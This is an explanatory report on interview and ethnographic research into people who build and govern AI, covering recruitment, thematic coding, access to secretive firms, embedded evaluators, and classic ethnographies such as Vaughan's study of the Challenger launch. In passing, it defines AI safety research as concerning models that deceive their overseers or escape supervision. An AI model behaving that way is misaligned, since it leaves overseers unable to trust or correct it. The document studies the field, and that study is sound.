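# Interview and Ethnographic Studies of People Who Work in the AI Industry

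## What field studies of AI practitioners are and how they are done

Field studies of AI practitioners are social research on people who are paid to build, test, manage or govern AI systems. Sociologists, management scholars and human-computer interaction researchers conduct these studies, mostly by interviewing practitioners and much more rarely by watching them work.

These studies try to find out what happens inside companies when, for example, an engineer finds a problem two weeks before a release. Since about 2018, large technology firms have issued AI principles, released software for measuring bias and hired staff to work on ethics, but outsiders can't tell from these measures what happens in such cases. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses "decoupling", a term from organizational sociology, for the possibility that such measures change little.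 A company may have a policy that bears little relation to daily work, or staff may follow a policy faithfully even though it does little to produce the outcome it promises. Outsiders can't distinguish either case from a policy that works, so researchers ask the people who work there.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They object to the usual talk of a "gap" between principles and practice because it assumes the principles are settled before the work begins. Their interviewees worked out what privacy required while handling particular data. One, whose organization runs a support chatbot, treated traceable data as a danger to the user, while an investigator treated it as the way to find victims. If Do-Ngoc and Carmel are right, a researcher has to learn what a principle means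 to the people applying it before asking whether they comply with it.

### Whom the studies are about

Responsible AI (RAI) is the usual name for company work that aims to make AI products fair, transparent, accountable and safe for the people they affect. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2022) presents an ontology, or structured list, of the roles in this work and the skills each needs. The roles range from data science and engineering to policy, design and management.

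As this report uses the term, AI safety research deals mainly with severe risks from advanced systems, such as a model that deceives its overseers or one that people can no longer supervise. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that could end human civilization. It traces work on fairness and accountability to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science.

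The two groups also tend to publish separately. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links were between people in the same group. This figure should be treated with some caution because they sorted by keyword and put 51% of the authors with two or more papers in a mixed category. *Whose Safety?* (2026), an analysis of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, also locates most peer-reviewed technical safety work at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and work on fairness, accountability and auditing mainly at three ethics conferences that supplied only 2.5% of the papers. A researcher who recruits at one group's conferences will probably meet few people from the other.

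Most people who build AI belong to neither group. They are engineers, data scientists and product managers, and they often encounter ethics or safety as a request from a colleague. Some researchers interview them for that reason. Ali and colleagues included four people who worked in machine learning without any responsible AI duties among their 25 interviewees, because they wanted the view of people who receive such requests.

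Job titles are a poor guide to which kinds of workers a study includes. Some of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues studied were on "Trust and Safety" teams, which at most platforms deal with abuse by users. Rismani and Moon apply "responsible AI practitioner" to roles that grew out of the AI safety and alignment communities as well. Two studies of "responsible AI" may therefore cover quite different people.

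### What each method records

An interview records what someone remembers, believes and is willing to say. Most studies in this field use semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher brings a list of questions but can also ask follow-up questions. A survey puts the same fixed questions to many people and shows what proportion gave each answer, but the researcher can't ask a respondent what "sometimes" meant. In a workshop, the researcher gives a group a task, such as revising a checklist, and records what they produce and how people in different jobs argue over it. Researchers often combine these methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) used both a survey and interviews to study AI safety and ethics experts, and attributes this choice to the research team's mix of quantitative and qualitative backgrounds. Such a description of the researchers' background, called a positionality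 statement, is common in this literature.

In participant observation, the researcher spends long periods with a group of people, joins in their activities and takes notes on what they do as they do it. Contextual inquiry is a related but more limited method, in which the researcher questions people at work about the task they are doing. An ethnography is a study of a group's practices and beliefs based mainly on participant observation, usually along with interviews and documents.

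*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) draws on twelve weeks of fieldwork in the summer of 2025. At a private American university, the first author joined a three-person team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. The researcher attended the daily half-hour meetings, read the team's Slack messages and email, and logged 70.8 hours of observation. They took brief notes during meetings and wrote full notes the same day under fixed headings such as "Decision Points" and "Rationales". Interviews followed at the end, with questions based on the notes.

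This close observation let the researcher follow one decision as it changed. The team wanted to record real consultations between teachers and teaching experts, but gave up because recording might have damaged the consultations. It then tried staging conversations, but these were too few and too messy. Next, it had 18 experts chat with a simulated teacher, which produced over 130 dialogues. That was still too few for training, so the team generated synthetic dialogues to bring the set to 1,000. Nobody evaluated the synthetic set directly, for lack of time. If a survey had asked whether experts supplied the training data, the team might have truthfully answered yes, even though most of the dialogues were synthetic.

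The cost is plain enough: a whole summer for one team of three, and in a university at that.

### One interview study, step by step

Ali and colleagues followed a procedure typical of the field and describe it in unusual detail. They began in 2022 by spending some 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics to identify the people involved. They used what they learned to build a spreadsheet of people to approach, which grew to 85 names as they looked for variety in position, background and type of company.

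They then recruited people by email and direct message, and asked those who took part to suggest others, a technique known as snowball sampling. They also followed suggestions from LinkedIn's recommendation algorithm. In all, they contacted more than 150 professionals and obtained 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or the advice of company lawyers. Snowball sampling helps here because people trust a colleague more than a stranger's email, but they tend to refer the researcher to people they like, so a sample can end up drawn from one circle of friends. Careful authors report how they recruited each participant. Do-Ngoc and Carmel, for example, reached six of their 14 participants through professional connections, three through their own searches and five through referrals.

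University researchers also need an ethics board's approval for such a study. In the United States, this is the institutional review board (IRB), which examines what the researchers will ask, what harm could follow and how they will store the data. It also approves how they will obtain consent. Ali and colleagues asked each participant to consent aloud to both the interview and the recording. Oral consent is useful when participants fear for their jobs because it leaves no signed form.

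The lead author interviewed each participant by video call for 30 to 70 minutes. Twenty-one participants agreed to be recorded. Four refused because of the risk to their position, so the study has only detailed notes of their interviews, which preserve the substance of an answer better than its wording. The team transcribed the recordings and changed the names of people and companies. The published paper uses pseudonyms such as "Kate", which let readers follow one person across quotations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel used letters instead and kept project details vague, since in a small field the details alone can identify someone.

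The resulting group was not a cross-section of the industry, and the paper does not present it as one. Twenty-four of the 25 participants had graduate degrees, 60% were men, and about half identified as white. Their companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands, so the study offers little evidence about start-ups.

### From transcript to theme

Twenty-five interviews produce several hundred pages of transcript. To condense them, researchers code the text by attaching a short label to each passage that bears on their question, then group the codes into themes. Braun and Clarke described the best-known version of this procedure in *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, a 2006 paper with well over 100,000 citations. They call a coded passage a data extract, and they define a theme as something that captures a patterned response or meaning in the data and matters to the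 research question.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fairness analyst tells an interviewer, "I sent the results on Tuesday, everyone said great catch, and on Thursday we shipped it anyway." The researcher might attach two codes, "praise for the finding" and "release unchanged". A program manager at another firm says, "People are happy to do the ethics review once the product has launched." That could get the code "review welcome once it delays nothing". After comparing the codes, the researcher writes a provisional theme that colleagues approve of ethics work as long as it doesn't delay the release. The researcher then rereads all the transcripts for passages that support or contradict the theme.

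In a later piece, *Everything changes… well some things do*, Braun and Clarke distinguish a theme of this sort from a topic summary. "Barriers to fairness testing" would be a topic summary, because it could group the analyst's complaint with poor software and missing data, which share only a subject. They think confusing the two is probably the most common fault in work that claims to follow their method.

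How often an idea appears in the data does not determine whether it is a theme. In one project that Braun and Clarke describe, on how talk shows presented lesbian and gay parents, the six main themes each appeared in between 2 and 22 of the 26 programmes. They also object to the phrase "themes emerged", because it hides the researcher's role in choosing them. In the example of the invented analyst, another researcher could focus on the two days between the results and the release and write a theme about testing that comes too late. Both readings fit the sentence, and only the rest of the material can give reason to prefer one.

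Researchers handle this freedom in different ways. Some have two people code the same text separately and measure how far they agree. In Braun and Clarke's own version, which they now call reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher's interpretation is part of the method. Szymanski and colleagues computed no agreement score and relied on discussion among co-authors, but they do show how they grouped codes into themes. For example, they put the code "loss of ownership" in a subtheme about giving away expertise, and put that subtheme in a theme about how the developers would use experts' feedback. Ali and colleagues used abductive analysis, which moves between data and theory. They first read the interviews for whatever problems people raised, then reread them with the idea of decoupling in mind. Readers can judge such a study by checking whether the quotations support the themes they are listed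 under.

### The size and shape of the literature

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest review so far of the part of this research that deals with responsible AI. It covers 161 peer-reviewed papers published up to August 2025, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. To qualify, a paper had to report empirical work with human participants, include people from industry, and deal with AI specifically rather than software in general. The review excluded studies of only public-sector developers or academics, so it would also exclude a study of the university chatbot team.

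The search started from 45 papers the authors already knew. They added keyword searches in computer science databases and in databases for other disciplines, such as PubMed and Web of Science, where they read only the first 300 results per query. Then they followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. Their published keyword string required abstracts to contain "practices", "perceptions", "needs" or "challenges", which may favour studies that set out to find difficulties.

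The number of papers grew quickly. The review lists 2 from 2019, 11 from 2020, 21 from 2022, 37 from 2023, 49 from 2024 and 21 from the first eight months of 2025. It gives no number for 2021, but subtracting the other years from the total leaves 20.

Interviews are the most common method, used in 106 of the papers with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appear in 28 papers and average 201 respondents, though a few very large samples raise that mean. Workshops appear in 26 papers, with about 12 people each. Many papers combine methods. Only three papers report contextual inquiry, and only two report a controlled experiment. Most of the evidence in this literature about work inside companies therefore comes from what practitioners told researchers.

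Two of the review's statistics are unreliable. It reports that the number of interviewees has a mean of 27, a range of 12 to 55 and a standard deviation of 25.79. At least one of these figures is wrong, because with that mean and range the standard deviation cannot exceed the square root of (27 − 12) × (55 − 27), or about 20.5. The review also gives the share of papers with participants from the United States as about 80% in one passage and 38.42% in another, without explaining the difference.

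These errors don't change the general picture of where the research comes from. Authors at American institutions contributed to 73 of the 161 papers. Sixty-two papers included participants from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Fewer than half reported their participants' gender and race, and many of those that did noted that white, Western men were overrepresented. In this literature, "industry practitioners" usually means people at American and European companies.

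## Studying powerful organizations and getting access to them

Ali and colleagues could interview only people who were willing and felt free to talk, which excluded most of those they approached. Anthropologists call research on people or organizations with more power than the researcher "studying up", and they have discussed this problem of access for half a century.

The discussion goes back to Laura Nader's essay "Up the Anthropologist" (1972). Nader wanted anthropologists, who had mostly studied poor and colonized people, to study companies and government agencies as well. She argued that students work with more energy when they study institutions that make them indignant. She also thought that leaving out the powerful made the science worse. Explaining poverty only from the lives of the poor omits the lenders, landlords and officials whose decisions shape those lives. Finally, she argued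 that citizens can't control institutions they don't understand. This last reason applies almost unchanged to AI companies, whose staff decide how a chatbot will answer people who had no part in the decision.

Nader expected colleagues to object that powerful people don't want to be studied, are busy, are scattered over many places, and can be dangerous to study. She doubted that any of this was new, because anthropologists had met suspicion everywhere they went and had learned to deal with it. Monahan and Fisher, writing about secretive organizations, are less confident and point out that people with relative power may be more likely to refuse.

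Nader accepted that participant observation would often be impossible. According to González (2012), she suggested relying instead on documents, interviews and what she called self-analysis, in which researchers record how members of the organization treat them, including when those members are evasive. For example, a researcher can learn something about a company from a press officer who answers every request with a brochure.

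### What changes when the subject has the power

Earlier anthropologists also studied secretive groups, but usually from a stronger position. González cites James Mooney, who collected the sacred formulas of Cherokee shamans in the 1880s and was in effect an agent of the US government. When a shaman he called Swimmer refused to share his songs, Mooney told him that other medicine men were already giving such material to government officials. Swimmer then agreed to cooperate.

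An AI company can refuse a sociologist's request for access, and it can sue a current or former employee who passes on confidential information. If it agrees to a study, it can ask to check the text before publication. It can also hire the researcher, which gives it some control over what the researcher studies next.

The usual ethics of fieldwork fits powerful organizations poorly. Souleles, an anthropologist of finance, argues in *How to think about people who don't want to be studied* (2021) that many of anthropology's norms serve to protect people with little power. An AI company is far more powerful than any visiting academic, but a junior fairness analyst there can lose her job for talking to one. A researcher can therefore be studying up with respect to the company while owing the analyst all the usual protection.

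### Contact across many places

Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork among nuclear weapons scientists, took up Nader's problem in "Studying Up Revisited" (1997). He wrote that participant observation "does not travel well up the social structure". Anthropologists had designed it for small communities where a stranger could join in daily life and was unlikely to be told to leave private property. Gusterson proposed replacing it with "polymorphous engagement", in which the researcher meets people at many scattered sites, sometimes online, and gathers material from whatever mix of sources is available.

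When González studied the Human Terrain System, a Pentagon program that placed social scientists in combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan, hardly anyone at the Department of Defense would discuss the details with him, so he began with documents. He learned from an army journal that an anthropologist had helped design the program, and from budget papers which mapping software its teams used. One team member's blog vanished shortly after González criticized it in print, and he points to the Internet Archive as a way to recover such pages. He also warns that much of the openly available material was public relations and needed to be checked.

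Researchers have less public information about a private AI company than about the Pentagon, which must file budget reports with Congress, because the company mostly decides for itself what to publish about its internal work. This makes interviews more important. Most studies of AI practitioners mix public events and video calls, and look like a modest version of what Gusterson proposed.

In *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*, Rubinstein (1998) accepted that Gusterson's approach was necessary for many questions about elites. He added that a researcher who studies up still has to gain access, build trust and interpret what people say, just as a researcher in a village does.

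Some researchers get inside by persistence. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), a study of how corporate managers decide what is right, the sociologist Robert Jackall approached many companies, and most refused. He eventually gained access to a textile company, a chemical company and a public relations firm, and gave them all pseudonyms. Because these firms agreed to something most others turned down, they may not be typical of corporations in general.

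### Refusals in research on AI

Ali and colleagues made more than 150 approaches and obtained 25 interviews, or about one in six. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to talk about AI systems that could take over AI research, and 25 agreed, or about one in seven.

Such figures combine several kinds of refusal. Some people are busy or dislike interviews, and would have said no in any industry. But employers were the source of the non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and lawyers' worries about intellectual property that kept many people from talking to Ali and colleagues. An NDA is a contract in which an employee promises to keep the employer's confidential information secret. The researcher hasn't signed it, so the legal risk of an interview falls mainly on the employee. These agreements are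 often broad, and an employee may not know whether describing last week's launch meeting would break one, so it is safer to say nothing.

Former employees may also not feel free to speak critically about a company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released most former staff from the promise.

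Confidentiality probably also affects the interviews that do take place. Ali and colleagues noticed that many participants moved from their own experiences to general analysis of the field, and the team distinguished between the two. They connect this habit with the participants' high level of education. It would also make sense for anyone under an NDA, because they could talk about the industry in general without revealing an employer's secrets.

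Sometimes the company refuses access. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners think about attacks on machine learning, such as tampering with a model's training data. They approached two large multinationals, and both declined after internal risk assessments. The team then turned to European start-ups, where it could present the project directly to the people in charge, and interviewed 15 practitioners, all at companies with fewer than 200 employees. The study therefore provides no evidence on large multinationals, which are more likely to have a separate security department.

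Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, say that most studies draw on big technology companies and universities because researchers can reach people there more easily. To correct for this, they interviewed 17 people at start-ups, non-technology companies and public bodies. Several companies turned them down, saying they "don't do ML". Hopkins and Booth also heard this phrase from organizations whose marketing advertised machine learning.

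Both accounts can be true. Bieringer and colleagues observe that corporate research groups conduct many of the existing studies of industrial practitioners. Large companies are easy to study for people who work there or have close colleagues who do. They may be harder for an outsider researching security to enter than a thirty-person firm where the founder can be reached directly by email.

### Routes in, and what each tends to hide

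Official permission can give a researcher little access at first, as Rubinstein found in the late 1980s when he began studying a group of United Nations military observers based in Cairo. He had met the head of the parent mission at a conference, and after some months of letters and meetings he got permission to do his research. For diplomatic and security reasons, however, he could not ride in UN vehicles to the desert posts or go on patrol, which was the observers' main work. For six weeks he sat in the headquarters bar, the only public room in the building, four or five hours a day, four days a week. He couldn't buy anyone a coffee because the bar took only vouchers, which he had no right to buy. Some officers suspected he was writing a best seller and would sell the film rights.

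Because he persisted, the restriction on travel largely stopped applying in practice. But a researcher with a six-week grant would have left with notes only on a bar. In a technology company, the equivalent would be permission to attend lunches and all-staff talks but not the meetings where releases are decided. Researchers who enter with permission tend to miss whatever the company has placed off limits, along with anything staff won't say to someone management introduced.

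Personal networks give researchers quicker access. In *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, Souleles (2018) describes contacting one hundred private equity firms, which buy companies with borrowed and investors' money to resell them. Two showed interest and then went silent, and the rest declined or never replied. He contrasts this with the luck of other anthropologists of finance. One got a job as a runner at the Chicago Board of Trade through a family friend. Another took a university course and met a well-connected woman who helped draw up a list of about twenty women on Wall Street, nearly all of whom agreed to take part.

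Such luck, like snowball sampling, can confine a researcher to one circle of friends. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through referrals and contacts made in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains people for AI safety research. They tried to widen the sample by asking participants to suggest someone who might disagree with them, but the people an AI safety researcher knows well enough to recommend may still share many of that researcher's assumptions.

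Conferences let a researcher meet people without knowing anyone first. After his failure with the hundred firms, Souleles paid about $200, half the advertised price, to attend a one-day investors' conference, where he collected business cards from a dozen people. Five of them gave him interviews. Their referrals, and an event one of them was organizing, brought the total to fourteen. The people he met also had more varied jobs than the staff of any one firm would have.

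He acknowledges that he had advantages. As a white man in his late twenties, in a suit and from Columbia University, he looked like someone hoping to work in finance, and some informants may have been giving him careful career advice. People at conferences are also on their best professional behavior, and researchers who recruit there miss anyone whose employer doesn't send them. Field and colleagues recruited eight participants through workshops at two large machine learning conferences, including one workshop on models that improve themselves without human supervision. Researchers who attend such a workshop probably find the idea more plausible than their colleagues do. Product managers and company lawyers are less likely to attend.

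Former employees no longer need the company's permission to be interviewed, although their old agreements may still bind them. Eleven participants in Field and colleagues' study had experience at a frontier lab, meaning a company at the forefront of large language models, and four of them had left. Former employees can compare one employer with another, but they can't describe what has changed since they left, and the industry changes quickly. For those who left over a disagreement, it may also color their memories of the company, while their contented colleagues still work there and are harder to reach.

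The remaining way to get access is to take a job at the company. *Observers Observed* (Kneese, 2023) describes the ethnographers whom Xerox, Intel and other technology companies have hired, and Kneese's own time in such a role. Many of them saw themselves as outsiders studying their employer. A job gives a researcher a closer view of daily work than any interview can, but the employer has a use in mind for the research, and questions it has no reason to fund tend to stay hidden. Kneese cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Suchman and her colleagues borrowed methods from Scandinavian computer scientists who worked with trade unions to improve working life. When they presented those methods to Xerox, they played down the politics and stressed better product design.

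### Whether permission compromises a study

A company that admits a researcher may shape the findings by choosing which teams the researcher observes and when, and by suggesting whom to interview. A researcher who hopes to return has a reason to soften a finding even if nobody asks. Companies in the middle of a bitter internal dispute will tend to refuse access, so the studies that go ahead will tend to describe calmer workplaces.

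But studying a company without its permission also distorts the findings. The people who still talk have left, are angry enough to take the risk, or are senior enough not to worry about it. Company approval lets employees describe a particular project without breaking an agreement, which they often can't do in an unauthorized interview. In most cases, researchers also need permission to observe people at work without deception.

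Research with ties to a company can still produce unflattering results. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers took on great personal risk when they raised problems, even though one of the study's four authors worked at Google Research. However, the study used pseudonyms, so no particular employer had to answer for the finding.

The terms of access seem to matter more than whether the company gave permission. If a company picks the interviewees, the researcher can find others independently and compare what they say. A company veto over the text is much worse, because readers can't know what is missing. Field and colleagues let participants review their own quotations before publication, which protects the person who spoke and gives the employer no say over the conclusions. Researchers who work with a company's permission should publish what they agreed to, including who could cut what,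 so that readers can judge how much the arrangement was likely to matter.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders may gain a new kind of access to AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called for embedded third-party evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work within the companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported that month. As of early October, it is unclear what access any such evaluator has in practice, or which documents, meetings and staff they will be able to see.

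Even generous access of this kind would not by itself allow a study of workplace culture. Evaluators assess AI systems and the precautions around them, so they need models, test results and perhaps internal risk reports. An ethnographer needs staff's consent to be observed, a way to talk to them that their managers can't monitor, and the freedom to publish. An evaluator who wrote up lunch conversations without such consent would be breaking the ordinary rules of fieldwork, and staff would probably stop talking to them.

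Evaluators' work overlaps with that of social scientists at one point. An evaluator who reports a dangerous behavior shortly before a launch will be there to see who reads the report, who argues with it and whether the launch date changes. Interviewers have so far had to reconstruct such episodes from people's memories, usually those of only one side. If a company let evaluators publish an account of how it handled each serious finding, social scientists could compare its decisions with what practitioners tell them. Evaluators whose contracts keep that history confidential will become another group that can't talk to researchers about it.

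## Earlier ethnographies of engineers, laboratories and weapons scientists

Social scientists were studying engineers and scientists in closed organizations long before frontier AI labs existed. Three books from the 1990s remain the fullest examples of what researchers can learn this way. Gideon Kunda did his research inside a technology company, Diane Vaughan used NASA files made public after a disaster, and Hugh Gusterson studied a nuclear weapons laboratory mostly from outside the site.

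### The first laboratory studies

These studies could build on a small body of work about ordinary scientific laboratories. In 1975 the French philosopher Bruno Latour began 21 months at the Salk Institute in California, in a laboratory that studied brain hormones, where he worked part-time as a technician. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and the sociologist Steve Woolgar describe how the scientists turned animals and chemicals into written statements. An instrument produced a curve, people argued over it, and a successful claim gradually lost its qualifications. "This group reports that the substance may be X" became "the substance is X", and eventually a textbook mentioned it in passing.

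The same could happen to a claim about an AI system. A testing team might write that a model refused 97% of the harmful requests in one set of prompts, and someone might later shorten this to "the model refuses harmful requests" in a launch presentation. An observer who follows both documents can see where the qualifications were lost, but an interviewer who arrives a year later will probably hear only the short version.

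Sharon Traweek's *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988) compares particle physicists in California and Japan, focusing mainly on how newcomers became physicists. They learned a lot from talk, including gossip about whose equipment and results to trust. The physicists thought of their work as free of culture, and Traweek treats that belief as a central part of their culture. Karin Knorr Cetina's later idea of "epistemic cultures", which scholars have applied to the AI safety community, comes from the same tradition.

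### Kunda and the company that managed through shared values

Kunda's book *Engineering Culture*, published in 1992 and revised in 2006, began as a doctoral thesis of the same title, which he submitted at MIT's management school in 1987. He spent about a year in the engineering division of a large American firm he calls "Tech", which business writers admired for its informal way of working. He sat in on meetings and training sessions, interviewed staff at length, and collected speeches, newsletters and other internal texts.

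A supervisor at Tech could see whether an engineer was at her desk but not whether she was thinking hard about a circuit. Orders and close supervision are of little use for such work, and pay alone may not get someone to care about a design late at night. So managers tried to shape what engineers believed and felt about the company, hoping they would then drive themselves. Kunda calls this normative control. One manager told him that you can't make engineers do anything, because they have to want to. The manager wanted people to "have the religion and not know how they ever got it".

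The firm had grown from a couple of hundred employees to tens of thousands, and it spent heavily on spreading this religion. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, by Talking About Organizations, lists staged messages from leaders, trained culture experts and internal publications among the firm's methods, and also points to the fierce competition in project work. Nobody had to order engineers to give up their weekends, because they had volunteered for their projects, their reputations depended on them, and the people around them treated exhaustion as a sign of commitment.

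Tech's engineers understood what management was doing, and some analyzed its methods shrewdly. They might recite the official line in a meeting and make fun of it afterwards. But Kunda found that this irony gave them less freedom than they thought. Tech was proud of its openness, so an engineer who mocked the company in public was also demonstrating how open it was. Many still worked punishing hours for an ideology they claimed not to take seriously. Clerical and temporary workers escaped most of the pressure because management made little effort to win their loyalty, but they had much less autonomy than the engineers.

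In a later article with the same title, *Engineering Culture*, Kunda takes a position between writers who believed that such a culture let employees fulfil themselves and critics who saw only a tyrannical attempt to control their thinking. His evidence comes from one division of one firm, and he later wrote frankly about how he obtained it. *Reflections on becoming an ethnographer* (2013) describes institutional pressures that limit what researchers can ask and how they can ask it, and suggests ways around them.

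The case of Tech's engineers is relevant to interviews with AI practitioners. When a researcher at an AI company jokes about its mission, an interviewer can infer very little about whether the mission keeps that researcher at work on Sunday, even if the joke is sincere and makes the researcher seem independent of the mission.

### Vaughan and the O-rings

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had argued that it was too cold to launch. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled them.

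Vaughan, a sociologist, had worked on corporate misconduct and was looking for an organization that had broken rules. She told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the presidential commission's report on the accident made it look as if "amoral, calculating managers" had acted recklessly. Other social scientists explained the launch by groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of harmony. According to Astronomy, this was the dominant theory until Vaughan published her book.

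Vaughan spent about nine years on *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), according to *Risk in the rules*, Davies's interview with her from that year. She could not observe the decisions because they had already been made. But the commission had left more than 122,000 pages of documents in the National Archives, along with transcripts of its interviews with about 160 people, and Vaughan did interviews of her own. She used the records to work out how each decision had looked to the people making it, before anyone knew the outcome. She called this method "historical ethnography", as Aerossurance notes in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

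Vaughan found a sequence that kept repeating. A sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged it, investigated, and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. She calls this process the normalization of deviance, meaning that a group gradually comes to treat as normal something its own earlier standards would have ruled out.

Each joint in the shuttle's boosters had a primary O-ring and a backup, and the designers didn't expect hot gas to reach either one. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers took the boosters apart and found that gas had eroded 0.053 inches of a primary ring about 0.28 inches thick. They blamed small holes in the protective putty and changed the way workers applied it. The boosters from the next several flights were mostly clean, which suggested that the engineers had understood the problem.

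In February 1984 erosion appeared again. This time the engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring before the flow stopped. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held at about three times the pressure inside the booster. They concluded that erosion within this limit was no reason to stop flying. This followed from their numbers, but it meant that engineers who had treated any erosion as a fault now expected some and checked only whether it was within the limit.

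Worse signs followed in 1985. After a January launch, the coldest up to then, engineers found soot beyond the primary rings. Some suspected the cold, but such weather was rare in Florida and the backup rings had held. On a flight that April, a primary ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, failed completely, and gas also damaged the backup. NASA responded with a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. The responsible manager waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last. An engineer who had seen all these results at once in 1981 would probably have wanted to ground the shuttle, but the people involved kept flying because they saw the results one at a time, each with an analysis attached.

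The night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to stop recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, as it had been on the coldest earlier flight. This conflicted with their own record, because they had approved flights with damaged rings before, and soot had also got past a ring on a warm day. They were right to be afraid, but they couldn't prove the danger with the kind of numbers NASA expected.

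Vaughan's archival research led her to reject the idea that people at NASA had knowingly broken rules. She told Columbia Magazine that, while reading an exchange between a commission member and a NASA manager, she realized the commission didn't understand the language NASA people used and so misunderstood how they had made their decisions. For example, an outsider might think a manager who waives a launch constraint is setting a safety rule aside, but at NASA a waiver was a procedure under the rules, with its own review and signatures. When Vaughan checked actions that had looked like violations, she found people doing what the rules required. She concluded that the launch was, in her publisher's words, "a disastrous mistake", not misconduct. If so, following NASA's rules more strictly would not have saved the crew.

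Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, is a well-known critic of Vaughan's account. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he objected that her emphasis on culture leaves out power, since managers wanted a launch and overruled the engineers. His objection is strongest for the evening before the launch, when a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. It explains much less about the years before, when the engineers themselves kept signing off on damaged rings. After the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, Vaughan worked with the investigators, who found that NASA had come to accept strikes by falling foam in much the same way.

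### Gusterson outside the fence

Gusterson had meant to do fieldwork in Africa. In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, he recalls that an indulgent dissertation committee let him go to Livermore, California, instead in 1987, his third year of graduate school. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002) dates his research from 1984. Livermore is a small town with one of the country's two laboratories for designing nuclear weapons. The laboratory's physicists had produced the neutron bomb and the warhead for the MX missile.

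Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996) is an ethnography of weapons scientists. Their design work was classified, so Gusterson could not sit in their offices or watch them prepare a test. He lived in the laboratory's town for about two years, met scientists at church and socially, and interviewed many of them at home. He also spent time with protesters who wanted to close the laboratory. He later called this use of varied sites and sources polymorphous engagement.

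Gusterson could not see the scientists' classified work, but he could study how secrecy affected them and their families. MIT Technology Review recounts an interview in which a scientist's wife, who was sitting in, learned for the first time what project her husband worked on. Scientists also monitored their own behavior and avoided activities that might look suspicious, such as peace meetings. In a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group quotes, Gusterson writes that secrecy set the scientists apart as a "privileged but somewhat isolated elite", made them loyal to one another, and put them under a vague surveillance that some came to carry out on themselves.

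Gusterson also wanted to know how decent people came to feel at ease designing such weapons. They still thought about right and wrong. According to MIT News, he was surprised to find that three-quarters of them were active Christians and that a fair number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Some suffered when local churches condemned the laboratory in the 1980s. Most believed that the weapons existed to prevent a war and that nobody would ever use them. This belief gave them an answer to critics, but it doesn't explain how that answer came to seem obvious to a physicist just out of graduate school.

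He explains this through training and testing. A newcomer first went through a long security investigation, then learned what he could say and to whom, and helped with other people's experiments before he was responsible for one. The high point of a designer's career was a nuclear test of his own device, deep under the Nevada desert, after months or years of preparation. Gusterson treats the test as a rite of passage, a ceremony that changes a person's standing in the group. The designer risked failing in front of the colleagues whose opinion mattered most to him, and if the device worked, they accepted him as one of them.

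A successful test also strengthened the designers' shared belief that nuclear weapons are controllable in competent hands, because they had set out to control an enormous explosion and had done it. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the argument, this sense of mastery carried over to the military and political setting in which someone might use the weapons. A successful test in Nevada is evidence that the device works, not of what two governments will do in a crisis. The people involved found it hard to separate their confidence in the device from confidence about how it would be used.

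Gusterson's argument about nuclear testing relies on what scientists told him, because he couldn't attend a test. They had reason to keep in mind that he had been an anti-nuclear activist, and some may have sounded more settled than they were. His evidence about secrecy is stronger because he saw its effects in people's living rooms.

### Applying the comparison to AI labs

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the fullest case that frontier labs are drifting as NASA did. They find the same four conditions in the *Challenger* disaster, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners: commercial or political pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, people take past success as proof of safety, warnings get stuck in one part of the organization, and outside oversight loses its independence.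 They believe that all four exist at AI companies and that a lab could complete every safety procedure it has and still head for disaster.

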